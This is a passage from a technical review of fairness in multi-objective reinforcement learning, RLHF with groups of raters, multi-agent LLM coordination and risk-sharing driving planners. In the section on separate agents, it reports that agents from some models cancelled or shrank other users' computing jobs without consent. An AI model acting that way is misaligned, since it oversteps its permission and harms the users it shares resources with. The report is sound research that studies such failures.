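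*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which counting past rewards changes the best action. Two people have received 10 and 0 so far. One action would add (0, 10) and the other would add (5, 5). The Gini weights are 0.8 for the lower return and 0.2 for the higher. If the agent considers only future rewards, the actions score 2 and 5, so it would split the reward evenly. If it considers the totals, the first action leads to (10, 10), which scores 10, and the second leads to (15, 5), which scores 7, so it should give the whole reward to the person who has nothing.

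Forgetting past rewards can greatly reduce welfare. In an example from Fan and colleagues, one of n people, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. The agent then gives 1 to everyone except one person of its choice. If it leaves out the person who already has 1, everyone ends with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. If it leaves out anyone else, that person ends with 0 and Nash welfare is 0. An agent that can't remember who received the first reward has a 1 in n chance of choosing correctly, so with ten people its expected welfare is 0.1.

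The repair is to make the accumulated rewards part of the state. Let R be the list of discounted rewards that the parties have received so far, and let t be the number of steps taken. The agent gets no reward until the run ends, when it gets W(R). The recursion becomes

V(s, R, t) = the maximum over actions of E[V(s′, R + γᵗr, t + 1)],

with V = W(R) at the end. This is ordinary reinforcement learning again, but with far more states. If each party's total can take 11 values, three parties multiply the number of states by 1,331, and ten parties multiply it by about 26 billion.

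Fan and colleagues prove that this difficulty can't be avoided in general. When an agent hands out indivisible goods one at a time and chooses who gets each, finding the policy with the highest Nash welfare means finding the best division of those goods. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee getting within a certain constant factor of the best division. Fan and colleagues also note that an efficient method exists for maximizing the Nash welfare of expected returns when the environment is small enough to list its states.

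That order has its own memory problem, because the right action may depend on runs that didn't happen. In a test environment that Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, use, a ship travels from planet A to planet B and back. The aim is the shortest average time among plans that succeed at least 88% of the time. On each leg, a slow route always succeeds and a direct route succeeds 90% of the time. (Teleporting is instant, but it succeeds only 85% of the time, so no plan that uses it qualifies.)

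An agent that has reached B can take the direct route home, since its 90% chance of success is above the target. But two direct legs succeed only 81% of the time, which is below the target, so the outward leg would have to be slow, and the round trip would take 19.9 units of time on average. Going out directly and returning slowly also succeeds 90% of the time and takes only 14.5 units on average. The agent at B can find this plan only if it counts the trips that failed before reaching B, which the accumulated rewards of the current trip don't record. Epstein and Segal's updated weights similarly required society, after heads, to consider what would have happened on tails.

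### What a single reward can't express

A designer usually can't avoid these complications by using a single Markov reward function, which depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that usually no such function has the same effect.

Skalse and Abate's first theorem is that a Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by the parties' expected returns only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those returns. For instance, suppose an agent makes one decision, whether to give 1 to Ann or to Bob. Under maximin, always choosing Ann and always choosing Bob both score 0, while tossing a coin scores 0.5. But a single reward that makes the first two policies equally good must give the coin toss the same expected return, because that return is the average of theirs. A Markov reward can express maximin only if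 one party is the worst off under every policy, in which case the agent can maximize that party's return. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to Harsanyi's.

The second theorem concerns aversion to risk in a single return. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, a Markov reward can change the returns of all possible runs while preserving their order only by multiplying them by a positive constant and adding another constant. This rules out the logarithmic, exponential and quadratic functions that economists use to represent risk aversion.

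These results are about ranking all policies or runs correctly. If a designer only needs one deterministic, memoryless policy to rank first, some Markov reward will achieve that. Skalse and Abate focus on full rankings because training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also order the imperfect ones correctly. The fix that uses accumulated rewards is consistent with the theorems because it changes what counts as a state.

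### Welfare Q-learning step by step

Fan and colleagues' algorithm, Welfare Q-learning, uses the accumulated rewards to choose actions but leaves them out of its learning table. For every state s and action a, the table holds a list Q(s, a) with an estimate of each party's future return. Each step of a run has four parts:

1. The agent chooses the action with the highest W(R + γᵗQ(s, a)), except that it sometimes acts at random to explore.
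2. It observes the rewards r and the next state s′. There it finds the action a* with the highest W(γQ(s′, a*)), ignoring R.
3. It moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a*).
4. It adds γᵗr to R and continues from s′.

The table needs only n numbers for each state and action, however many histories are possible. But the second part can pick an action the agent wouldn't take. In the earlier example of two people with 10 and 0, using Nash welfare and no discounting, the agent correctly prefers adding (0, 10), for a total of (10, 10), to adding (5, 5). Without R, however, (0, 10) scores 0 and (5, 5) scores 5, so the table passes (5, 5) back to the previous state. There the agent predicts a total of (15, 5), which scores about 8.7, although it would achieve 10. If it could instead end the run with 9 for each person, it would do that and miss the score of 10.

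Fan and colleagues present a proof that the table converges for any welfare function. The proof requires an update to bring any two tables closer together, but near-ties seem to violate this. For example, two actions with estimates of (1, 4) and (4, 1) tie under Nash welfare. A tiny change in either estimate can switch a* from one action to the other, which moves each party's target by about 3. Ding and colleagues consider this sensitivity a practical problem because small errors in the estimates can lead an agent to choose an action with very different rewards.

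In Fan and colleagues' simulation of a taxi serving several routes, the algorithm achieved the highest Nash welfare of the methods they compared. The best weighted sum produced the most total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because it favoured the shortest routes. Switching between policies trained for single routes did almost as well as the new algorithm, but only after a search showed that the taxi should switch every 227 steps.

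Other methods avoid the recursion. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hayes, Reymond and colleagues, 2022) describes one that plays out a whole run, applies the utility function to the accumulated and future rewards together, and makes the actions from high-scoring runs more likely. The policy also receives the accumulated rewards as an input. The paper's own algorithms apply the utility function in the same way when planning, by simulating many possible continuations before each action.

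### Adding a tail measure

A welfare function that favours equality may do little about runs that are bad for everyone. Suppose one policy gives each party 5 in 90% of runs and 0 in the other 10%, while another always gives each party 4. The expected minimum is 4.5 for the first policy and 4 for the second. If we instead average the minimum over the worst 10% of runs (its CVaR at 10%), the first policy scores 0 and the second scores 4, so the second ranks higher.

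Vamplew and colleagues treat CVaR of a single return as one more utility function. They suggest training policies for several levels of caution and letting a person choose among them. The idea extends to several parties if the designer first computes the welfare X of each run. The CVaR of X at share τ equals the highest value, over all cut-offs b, of

b − E[max(b − X, 0)] / τ.

For any fixed b, this is the average of a quantity that depends only on the run's final welfare. An agent whose state includes the accumulated rewards can maximize it by the ordinary recursion, and the designer can repeat the training with other values of b and keep the best result. For the first policy above, setting b to 5 gives 5 in the good runs and 5 − 5/0.1 = −45 in the bad ones, which averages to the correct value of 0.

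Tail measures also need more data, since at a share of 5% only 50 of 1,000 runs fall in the tail. Using the lowest individual CVaR is even harder, because it puts the average over runs inside the minimum. The agent then also faces the ship's problem and has to consider runs other than the current one.

### Experiments and guarantees

Siddique and colleagues trained sets of policies for different preferences, so that users could choose one later. Their first method maximizes generalized Gini welfare, the second adds accumulated rewards to the state, and the third also lets the policy randomize. They tested the methods on a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, a grid with three kinds of resource, and an online shop advertising seven products. In all three, the methods achieved higher Gini welfare than three existing methods that ignore fairness. For the otters and abalone, adding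 accumulated rewards to the state improved the score, and letting the policy randomize improved it further.

They also measured hypervolume, which reflects the range and quality of the trade-offs that a set of policies offers. The third method's hypervolume was higher than the best existing method's by 3% for the otters and abalone, 39% on the grid and less than 1% in the shop, where the difference was much smaller than the variation between training runs. These figures suggest that pursuing fairness didn't narrow the users' choices, but they don't measure fairness. The "parties" were species, resources and products, so we can't tell from these experiments how people would fare.

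Siddique and colleagues argue that the search can be limited to policies that maximize some weighted sum of returns. This works for the welfare of expected returns if the agent may randomize, but it can fail for expected welfare. Suppose three policies give two people returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No weighted sum ranks the third policy first. Tossing a coin between the first two gives each person an expected return of 5, which beats 4. But with Gini weights of 0.8 for the worse-off person and 0.2 for the better-off, every run of the coin toss has a welfare of 2, compared with 4 for the third policy.

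Kim and colleagues build a small portfolio of policies for a designer who can't decide how much inequality aversion to use. For every power p from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy in the portfolio achieves a chosen share α of the best possible score. The search starts at p = −ln(n) / ln(1/α), which is about −24 for 12 parties and a share of 0.9. At that power, the power mean is at most 1/α times the minimum, so the policy that maximizes it is also good enough for maximin. The algorithm then finds a higher p up to which that policy remains good enough, adds the best policy for the new p, and repeats until p reaches 1.

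The table shows the lowest share of the best score that each portfolio achieved across the values of p.

| Setting | Policies in portfolio | Kim and colleagues' method | Policies for random values of p | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 |
| Health workers' calls to mothers in India | 2 | 0.982 | 0.941 | 0.545 |
| Simulated taxi with four routes | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

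The taxi test used expected welfare, and the other two tests used the welfare of expected returns. In each setting, "best" means the best in a fixed set of policies trained beforehand, so a better policy could exist outside the set. The method needed 43 searches for the best policy to build the disaster portfolio, while a version that needed only four reached 0.921. With a portfolio, people still make the moral choice, but they can see which groups gain and lose under each option.

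Two recent sets of theorems compare the orders directly. In *Fair Prophets*, Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026) consider an agent that divides one unit of a resource among n people who arrive one at a time. The agent knows the probabilities of each person's possible benefits in advance but learns the actual benefit only when that person arrives. They compare the agent's score with that of a "prophet" who sees everyone's benefit before deciding. The table gives the share of the prophet's score that the best agent can guarantee, whatever the probabilities.

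| Power p | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | at least 0.193 |
| 0 (Nash welfare) | 1/2 | 1 |
| Below 0 | 1/2 | 1/n |

Nash welfare is easy to maximize in the second order because its formula multiplies the shares together separately from the benefits. An equal split is therefore best in every run, so foresight doesn't help. With a power below 0 and ten people, the guarantee drops to 10%, which an equal split also achieves. These guarantees are for the worst case, and an agent may do much better on a typical problem. But if the agent has only past samples instead of the true probabilities, even the welfare of expected returns has a guarantee of just 1/n for powers below 0, however many samples there are. An agent with a strong aversion to inequality can therefore need information that its training data don't supply.

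*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies a planner who asks people where they live along a road and then builds one facility. The planner wants to protect whoever has to travel farthest, but people may lie, so the rule for choosing the site must give nobody a reason to misreport. One such rule tosses a coin between the leftmost and rightmost reported addresses. Everyone then expects to travel half the distance between those two addresses, which is the lowest possible value for the longest expected distance. After the toss, however, the person at the other end always travels the whole distance, twice as far as they would to a facility in the middle. No truthful rule can guarantee an expected longest distance below 1.5 times the optimum. With many dimensions instead of a road, the advantage of the ex ante order almost disappears, and the best guarantee is close to twice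 the optimum under both orders.

### Language models and groups of raters

Developers of language models face similar choices when the people who rate answers disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers. Developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, then train the language model to score well on it. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) found in a controlled setting that averaging everyone's preferences left minority groups systematically underserved.

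In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each group of raters. The language model then maximizes

the minimum over groups u of E[rᵤ − β × drift],

where rᵤ is group u's reward and the drift term penalizes departures from the original model. The average over prompts is inside the minimum, so this is the welfare of expected returns. A group may get very bad answers to some prompts if its other answers make up for them.

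The minimum also requires a common zero, which the ratings don't provide. The reward models predict choices from the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding 5 to one group's reward for every answer leaves that group's predicted choices unchanged.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF also has a weakness when the worst-off group is small. They repeated an experiment on film reviews in which the majority of raters preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly unless it made up at least about 20% of the raters. With few ratings to learn from, the minority's reward model was inaccurate, so maximizing it did little for the minority. Their method uses everyone's ratings to learn features that all groups share, and uses each group's ratings only to weight those features. It improved on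 MaxMin-RLHF's win rate by up to 20%.

Another successor, *APPA* (2026), gives every group some weight at each step, whereas MaxMin-RLHF uses only the worst-off group. This is meant to improve both the average and the worst result, and it resembles replacing the minimum with a generalized Gini function.

A language model also affects people who don't rate its answers. If a manager asks for help writing a harsh reference about a former employee, raters may approve of the wording, but no group's reward includes the effect on the employee. Ratings also measure what raters think of an answer, which may differ from how the answer affects them.

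### One agent for everyone or one agent each

These methods all assume that one agent acts for all the parties. Increasingly, each person has their own agent, and those agents interact over shared resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for everyone with separate agents in 77 scenarios, using up to five recent models. For the results in the table, the separate agents could message each other.

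| Task and measure | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: one each | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic bookings: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

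In a fourth task, the agents arranged group meals and trips for which one user had made a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

The causes differed between tasks. With the computing budget, many agents never did anything, especially in larger teams. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5's agents acted at some point, but in teams of 16 only 10% did. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents often had the facts they needed but booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the group orders, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out before reading it.

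Simple fixes worked well when they addressed the cause. Clearer instructions about urgent bookings raised the clinic teams to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the single agents. Blocking checkout until an agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of Opus 5's failed group orders, while just rerunning them fixed 45.5%. So the gap doesn't show that separate agents must do worse. The single agent also had the advantage of receiving every user's request directly.

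Paliskara and colleagues didn't train any of these agents on a welfare function, and their scores for the computing task measure total value. Agents running some of the other models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5's never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher totals than runs of the same scenario without it, so a designer who looked only at the total would have counted the interference as an improvement.

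## Driving tests that compare selfish with shared risk

A driving simulator lets researchers repeat the same traffic scene and change only whose risk the car counts. Three research groups have done this since 2022, each comparing a "selfish" or "egoistic" car, which counts only the risk to itself, with one that also counts the risk to other road users.

### Estimating harm before a crash

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) introduced the planner that the later studies adapt or criticize. At every time step, the planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each creates for every road user, and follows the one with the best overall score. It doesn't learn by trial and error. It takes a path above a set maximum risk only when it has no better option, and then ignores comfort and travel time. For instance,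 it stays behind a cyclist if overtaking would exceed the maximum.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. To estimate the harm to road user A in a collision with B, the planner first calculates how much A's velocity would change:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the relative speed of the two parties, and the lighter one undergoes most of the change. The harm is then

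H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c)),

where c depends on the point of impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to US crash records so that H tracks the chance of a serious injury. They made separate fits for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, and deliberately left out age, gender and damage to property.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) later used the same formula with c₀ = 4.457 and c₁ = 0.177. The table applies these values to a 1,500 kg car hitting a stationary 75 kg pedestrian. It assumes speeds in metres per second and ignores the point of impact.

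| Speed of the car | Harm to the pedestrian | Harm to the car's occupants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| 50 km/h | 0.108 | 0.013 |

Hitting the pedestrian at 10 km/h instead of 50 reduces the pedestrian's harm by about 0.09 and the occupants' harm by about 0.001. A selfish planner therefore has almost no incentive to slow down before the impact. It has some incentive to avoid the collision altogether, because the formula assigns the occupants a harm of about 0.011 even if the impact doesn't change the car's velocity.

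### Four terms in one cost

For each person, the planner multiplies probability by harm at every moment along a path and takes the highest result as the path's risk to that person. It then combines these risks in a weighted sum of four terms. In the table, Rᵢ is the risk to road user i and n is the number of road users.

| Term | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average risk | (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n |
| Inequality | the average gap between two people's risks, over all pairs |
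| Worst harm | (the largest harm anyone could suffer)^γ, with γ at least 1 |
| Responsibility | −(r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ), with each r at least 0 and below 1 |

The last term gives less weight to people who create danger, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road knowing the car will stop. Motor vehicles always get a small r because their mass and speed endanger others.

The average and inequality terms form an ex ante criterion because they compare people's expected harms. If the inequality term has a quarter of the weight of the average, the cost for two people is three quarters of the higher risk plus one quarter of the lower. The same rank weights came up in the debate over final outcomes.

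In their tests, however, Geisslinger and colleagues gave the terms equal weight, which can make the planner choose a path that raises one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose one path gives Ann a risk of 0.10 and Bob a risk of 0.02. The average is 0.06 and the gap is 0.08, for a total of 0.14. A second path raises Bob's risk to 0.10 and leaves Ann's the same. The average is then 0.10 and the gap is zero, so the total falls to 0.10. If the worst harm is the same on both paths, the planner chooses the second. This can happen whenever the inequality term has more than half the weight of the average.

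The responsibility term has a similar flaw. Geisslinger and colleagues gave it the same weight as the average so that the planner would never increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit. But their published formula divides the summed risks by n to get the average and doesn't divide the responsibility term. With two road users, someone with an r of 0.6 gets a combined weight of ½ − 0.6 = −0.1, so putting that person in more danger lowers this part of the cost. Dividing both terms by n would fix this.

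### When the principles conflict

Kirchmair and Paulo criticized the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), published in the same journal as the planner. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues summarize their objection in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), writing that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly conflict in certain situations. Geisslinger and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

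Such a conflict is easy to construct. Suppose Ann is in the car, Bob is on a bicycle, and the car can hold its course, swerve or brake. Braking makes a collision more likely but much gentler.

| Path | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Average | Gap | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Swerve | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Brake | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

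Holding course has the lowest average risk, swerving spreads risk most equally, and braking has the mildest worst case. A weighted sum still selects one of them, but the choice depends on numbers that someone has to set. With equal weights and no responsibility term, the car brakes if γ is 1, holds its course if γ is 7 and swerves if γ is 10. The worst harm outweighs the other terms at γ = 1 because it isn't multiplied by a small probability, and raising γ shrinks it.

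European Scientist quotes Franziska Poszler, one of the planner's designers, on why they focused on risk. In Poszler's view, traditional ethical theories led to a dead end because a car can't avoid violating some principle in many traffic situations, whereas probabilities allow finer judgments. This is a good argument against all-or-nothing rules, but it doesn't settle whether the car should hold, swerve or brake, since the table already includes the probabilities. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the weights aren't settled and want road users to agree on them.

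### Results from 2,000 scenes

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one and a standard one that didn't account for risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenes from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. Most risks were close to zero with all three planners, so they looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

The planners that accounted for risk lowered it for every group compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner left the car with about as much risk as the selfish one but created significantly less for others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as moving risk from vulnerable people to the car, with those people gaining more than the car loses.

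The simulated accidents were less encouraging, with pedestrians and cyclists suffering about as much total harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of accidents. If the estimates are wrong, that is a serious problem, because the ethical planner chooses paths by minimizing them and so could achieve low estimated risk without preventing many injuries. I would therefore give the accident result more weight than its small sample suggests, and treat the lower risk values mainly as evidence that the planner does what its designers intended.

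The other road users in the simulation followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of the test. The simulation also couldn't show whether people would take advantage of a car that always gave way, a concern that was one reason for having the term.

### Training agents with shared costs

Li and Okhrin turned the first three terms into a cost for reinforcement learning. Their agent chooses a target speed and a position on the road, and conventional software then steers the car. The agent earns rewards for speed, progress and arriving, and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

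The cost is separate from these rewards, and the agent has to keep its expected total below a limit. Training searches for a policy that maximizes

J − λ(D − η),

where J is the expected return, D is the expected discounted cost and η is the limit. While the cost is above the limit, training raises λ, so each further unit of cost counts for more. When the cost is below the limit, λ falls again, but never below zero.

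The shared-risk agents gave the average risk, the inequality and the worst harm a weight of 3.33 each. The selfish agents counted only the average risk to the car, with a weight of 10. Because most moments in traffic carry almost no risk, Li and Okhrin also made the agents train more often on moments they had predicted badly, including rare dangerous ones. They trained the agents on 1,300 scenes that Waymo had recorded in US cities and tested them on 75 others.

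The table shows the full agent's average results, each followed by its spread. An agent trained with neither cost had a risk to others of 0.398 ± 0.177 and a risk to itself of 0.082 ± 0.054.

| Cost limit | Risk to others, shared costs | Risk to others, selfish costs | Car's own risk, shared costs | Car's own risk, selfish costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.071 ± 0.074 | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.041 ± 0.014 |
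| 0.75 | 0.088 ± 0.088 | 0.157 ± 0.131 | 0.031 ± 0.017 | 0.044 ± 0.023 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 ± 0.076 | 0.119 ± 0.116 | 0.031 ± 0.012 | 0.025 ± 0.011 |

At the strictest limit, the selfish costs lowered the risk to others from 0.398 to 0.099, which is 91% of the reduction that shared costs achieved. The car's caution about itself protected strangers because a crash endangers both parties, whereas in the example of Spread and Dump, caution on behalf of some people hurt a stranger. The remaining difference between shared and selfish costs, 0.028, is less than half of either spread.

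The selfish agents weren't entirely selfish, because their reward already included a penalty for hitting other people. We can't tell from this experiment how they would behave without that penalty.

Li and Okhrin also trained three simpler designs. Each cell in the next table gives the risk to others with shared costs, then with selfish costs. The spreads were between 0.10 and 0.19.

| Design | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
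|---|---|---|---|
| No extra replay of badly predicted moments | 0.165 / 0.154 | 0.139 / 0.128 | 0.134 / 0.176 |
| No memory of earlier moments | 0.213 / 0.158 | 0.145 / 0.137 | 0.166 / 0.129 |
| Cost subtracted from the reward, with no limit | 0.158 / 0.164 | same | same |

Shared costs did worse at all three limits for the design without memory, and at the two stricter limits for the design without extra replay. When the full agent is included, shared costs did better in five of ten comparisons. Li and Okhrin attribute the poor results to ineffective training. In the training runs they plotted with shared costs and a limit of 1.0, only the full agent settled below the limit. The explanation is plausible, but it means that the benefit of counting other people depended on a training method good enough to use the information.

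At the two stricter limits, shared costs also reduced the car's own risk, and Li and Okhrin conclude that cooperative driving benefits the car as well. A simpler possible explanation is that the same limit is tighter for an agent with shared costs than for a selfish one. Suppose at some moment the car's risk is 0.02, a pedestrian's is 0.08 and the worst possible harm is 0.1. With γ = 1, the shared cost is 3.33 × (0.05 + 0.06 + 0.1), or about 0.7, while the selfish cost is at most 10 × 0.02 = 0.2. The agent with shared costs might therefore have to drive more cautiously to stay within the limit, which would protect everybody, including its own passengers. It would be fairer to compare the two agents with limits adjusted so that both made equal progress.

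Li and Okhrin looked separately at dangerous moments, when a collision was less than two seconds away at current speeds and the risk to someone else was above 0.25. At the strictest limit, the full agent with shared costs had three isolated cases, fewer than the selfish version. The agent with neither cost had the most.

They also replayed some individual scenes. In one, the full agent stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road while the comparison agents tried to overtake. In another, it gave way to a vehicle merging in front of it despite having the right of way, while two of the other agents crashed. These scenes compare the full agent with weaker designs, so they don't isolate the effect of sharing costs.

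The latest version of the paper, retitled *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), reports 25% to 45% fewer conflicts at matched task success across two interactive benchmarks and five random seeds. Comfort stayed within 5%. This is stronger evidence that the whole method works in traffic, but it doesn't separate the effect of shared costs from that of the other improvements.

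### Risk from the other driver's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and then cuts in. The automated car may have correctly calculated that the gap is large enough, but the other driver doesn't know what the automated car is about to do.

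Their own planner therefore makes two estimates for each pair of vehicles. One uses the car's uncertainty about the other driver's movements, and the other uses the other driver's uncertainty about the car's. With N other road users, the three versions of the planner minimize these risk costs, along with costs for straying from the route and target speed:

- Egoistic: (w/N) × the sum of the risks from the car's perspective.
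- Altruistic: (w/N) × the sum of the risks from the others' perspectives.
- Collective: the average of the egoistic and altruistic costs.

The planner adds up each of these over the next few seconds. The collective cost is a plain total multiplied by a constant, so it contains no preference for equality. It also gives the car's own risk half the weight it has in the egoistic cost, while the weight on keeping to the route stays the same, so we should expect the car to accept somewhat more risk.

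Tolksdorf and colleagues ran the planners in 683 CommonRoad scenes. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version cut the average risk cost per other road user by between 8.4% and 22.3%, and raised the car's own risk cost by between 7.5% and 8.7%. These percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net change in risk. But overall risk was never higher with the collective version than with the egoistic one, and in some settings it was lower.

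Protecting others had little effect on how far the car travelled. In all nine combinations of scene type and uncertainty level, its average distance under the collective version was within 2% of that under the egoistic version. Its driving could still differ noticeably. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it to pass.

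Whichever side the planner ignored bore significantly more risk. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk because it exposed the car to much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did. At the T-junctions, it brought the car closer, on average, to the nearest vehicle than the egoistic version did. This is evidence for including the operator among the parties. Leaving the operator's row out of the outcome table, as a designer worried about selfish agents might do, can shift harm just as leaving out a bystander can.

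The range of scenes was narrow. Of the 683 scenes, 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging, and only the remaining 65 came from recorded highway traffic. As in the 2022 test, other road users didn't react to the car.

The more serious limitation is how the planner estimates other people's uncertainty. Methods for predicting what another driver expects are still at an early stage, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, using the same level for everyone in a scene. They also assumed that other drivers' average prediction matched the car's actual plan.

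These assumptions can change what the car does. In one merging scene, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when uncertainty was low, but slowed down and waited for a larger gap when uncertainty was moderate or high. Tolksdorf and colleagues regard this as a form of self-reflection that makes the car more socially acceptable. But if the other driver is looking at a phone, the car may wrongly assume the driver can predict its movements, misjudge the risk to them, and take the narrow gap. Since simulated drivers stuck to their paths, the test couldn't show what happens when the car surprises someone.

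### Average harm and rare disasters

All three studies mainly measure expected harm, which counts a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 the same as a 1% chance of a harm of 1. The tests therefore support counting more parties, but they give little evidence on whether to apply a tail measure to those parties' outcomes.

The worst-harm term is an exception, since it ignores probability. But neither Geisslinger and colleagues nor Li and Okhrin compared results with and without it, so we don't know how it affected them. The 100 highest risks in the 2022 test are the planner's highest estimates of expected harm, so they are not a tail measure of the harm people actually suffered.

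Li and Okhrin's method of estimating collisions is especially unsuited to rare events. They first check whether the car's planned path overlaps with the other road user's most likely path. If it doesn't, they set the probability of a collision to zero. If it does, they use e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the car and the other road user's predicted position, measured in standard deviations. They would therefore assign zero risk to a cyclist who will probably pass 20 cm from the car but might easily wobble by a metre, and no risk measure can correct this.

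All three studies also predict the movements of other vehicles with the same neural network. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that it often made physically impossible predictions and was overconfident about the first moments. They used a simpler method whenever a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit. Overconfidence matters most for unlikely movements, because assigning too much probability to the most likely path leaves too little for the others.

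Tolksdorf and colleagues reported how much total risk varied between scenes. The spread was smallest for the collective version in four of the nine combinations and for the egoistic version in the other five. Unusually safe scenes widen the spread just as unusually dangerous ones do, so it doesn't show which version had less severe disasters. None of the studies reported how often one crash harmed several people, although Keeney's conflict is a reason to check this when a planner tries to equalize risks.

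To test a tail measure, researchers would need to compare injuries in the worst runs of two agents, one trained on average harm and the other on CVaR. Both agents would have to count harm to the same parties and make equal progress. With 75 test scenes, the worst 5% is only about four scenes.
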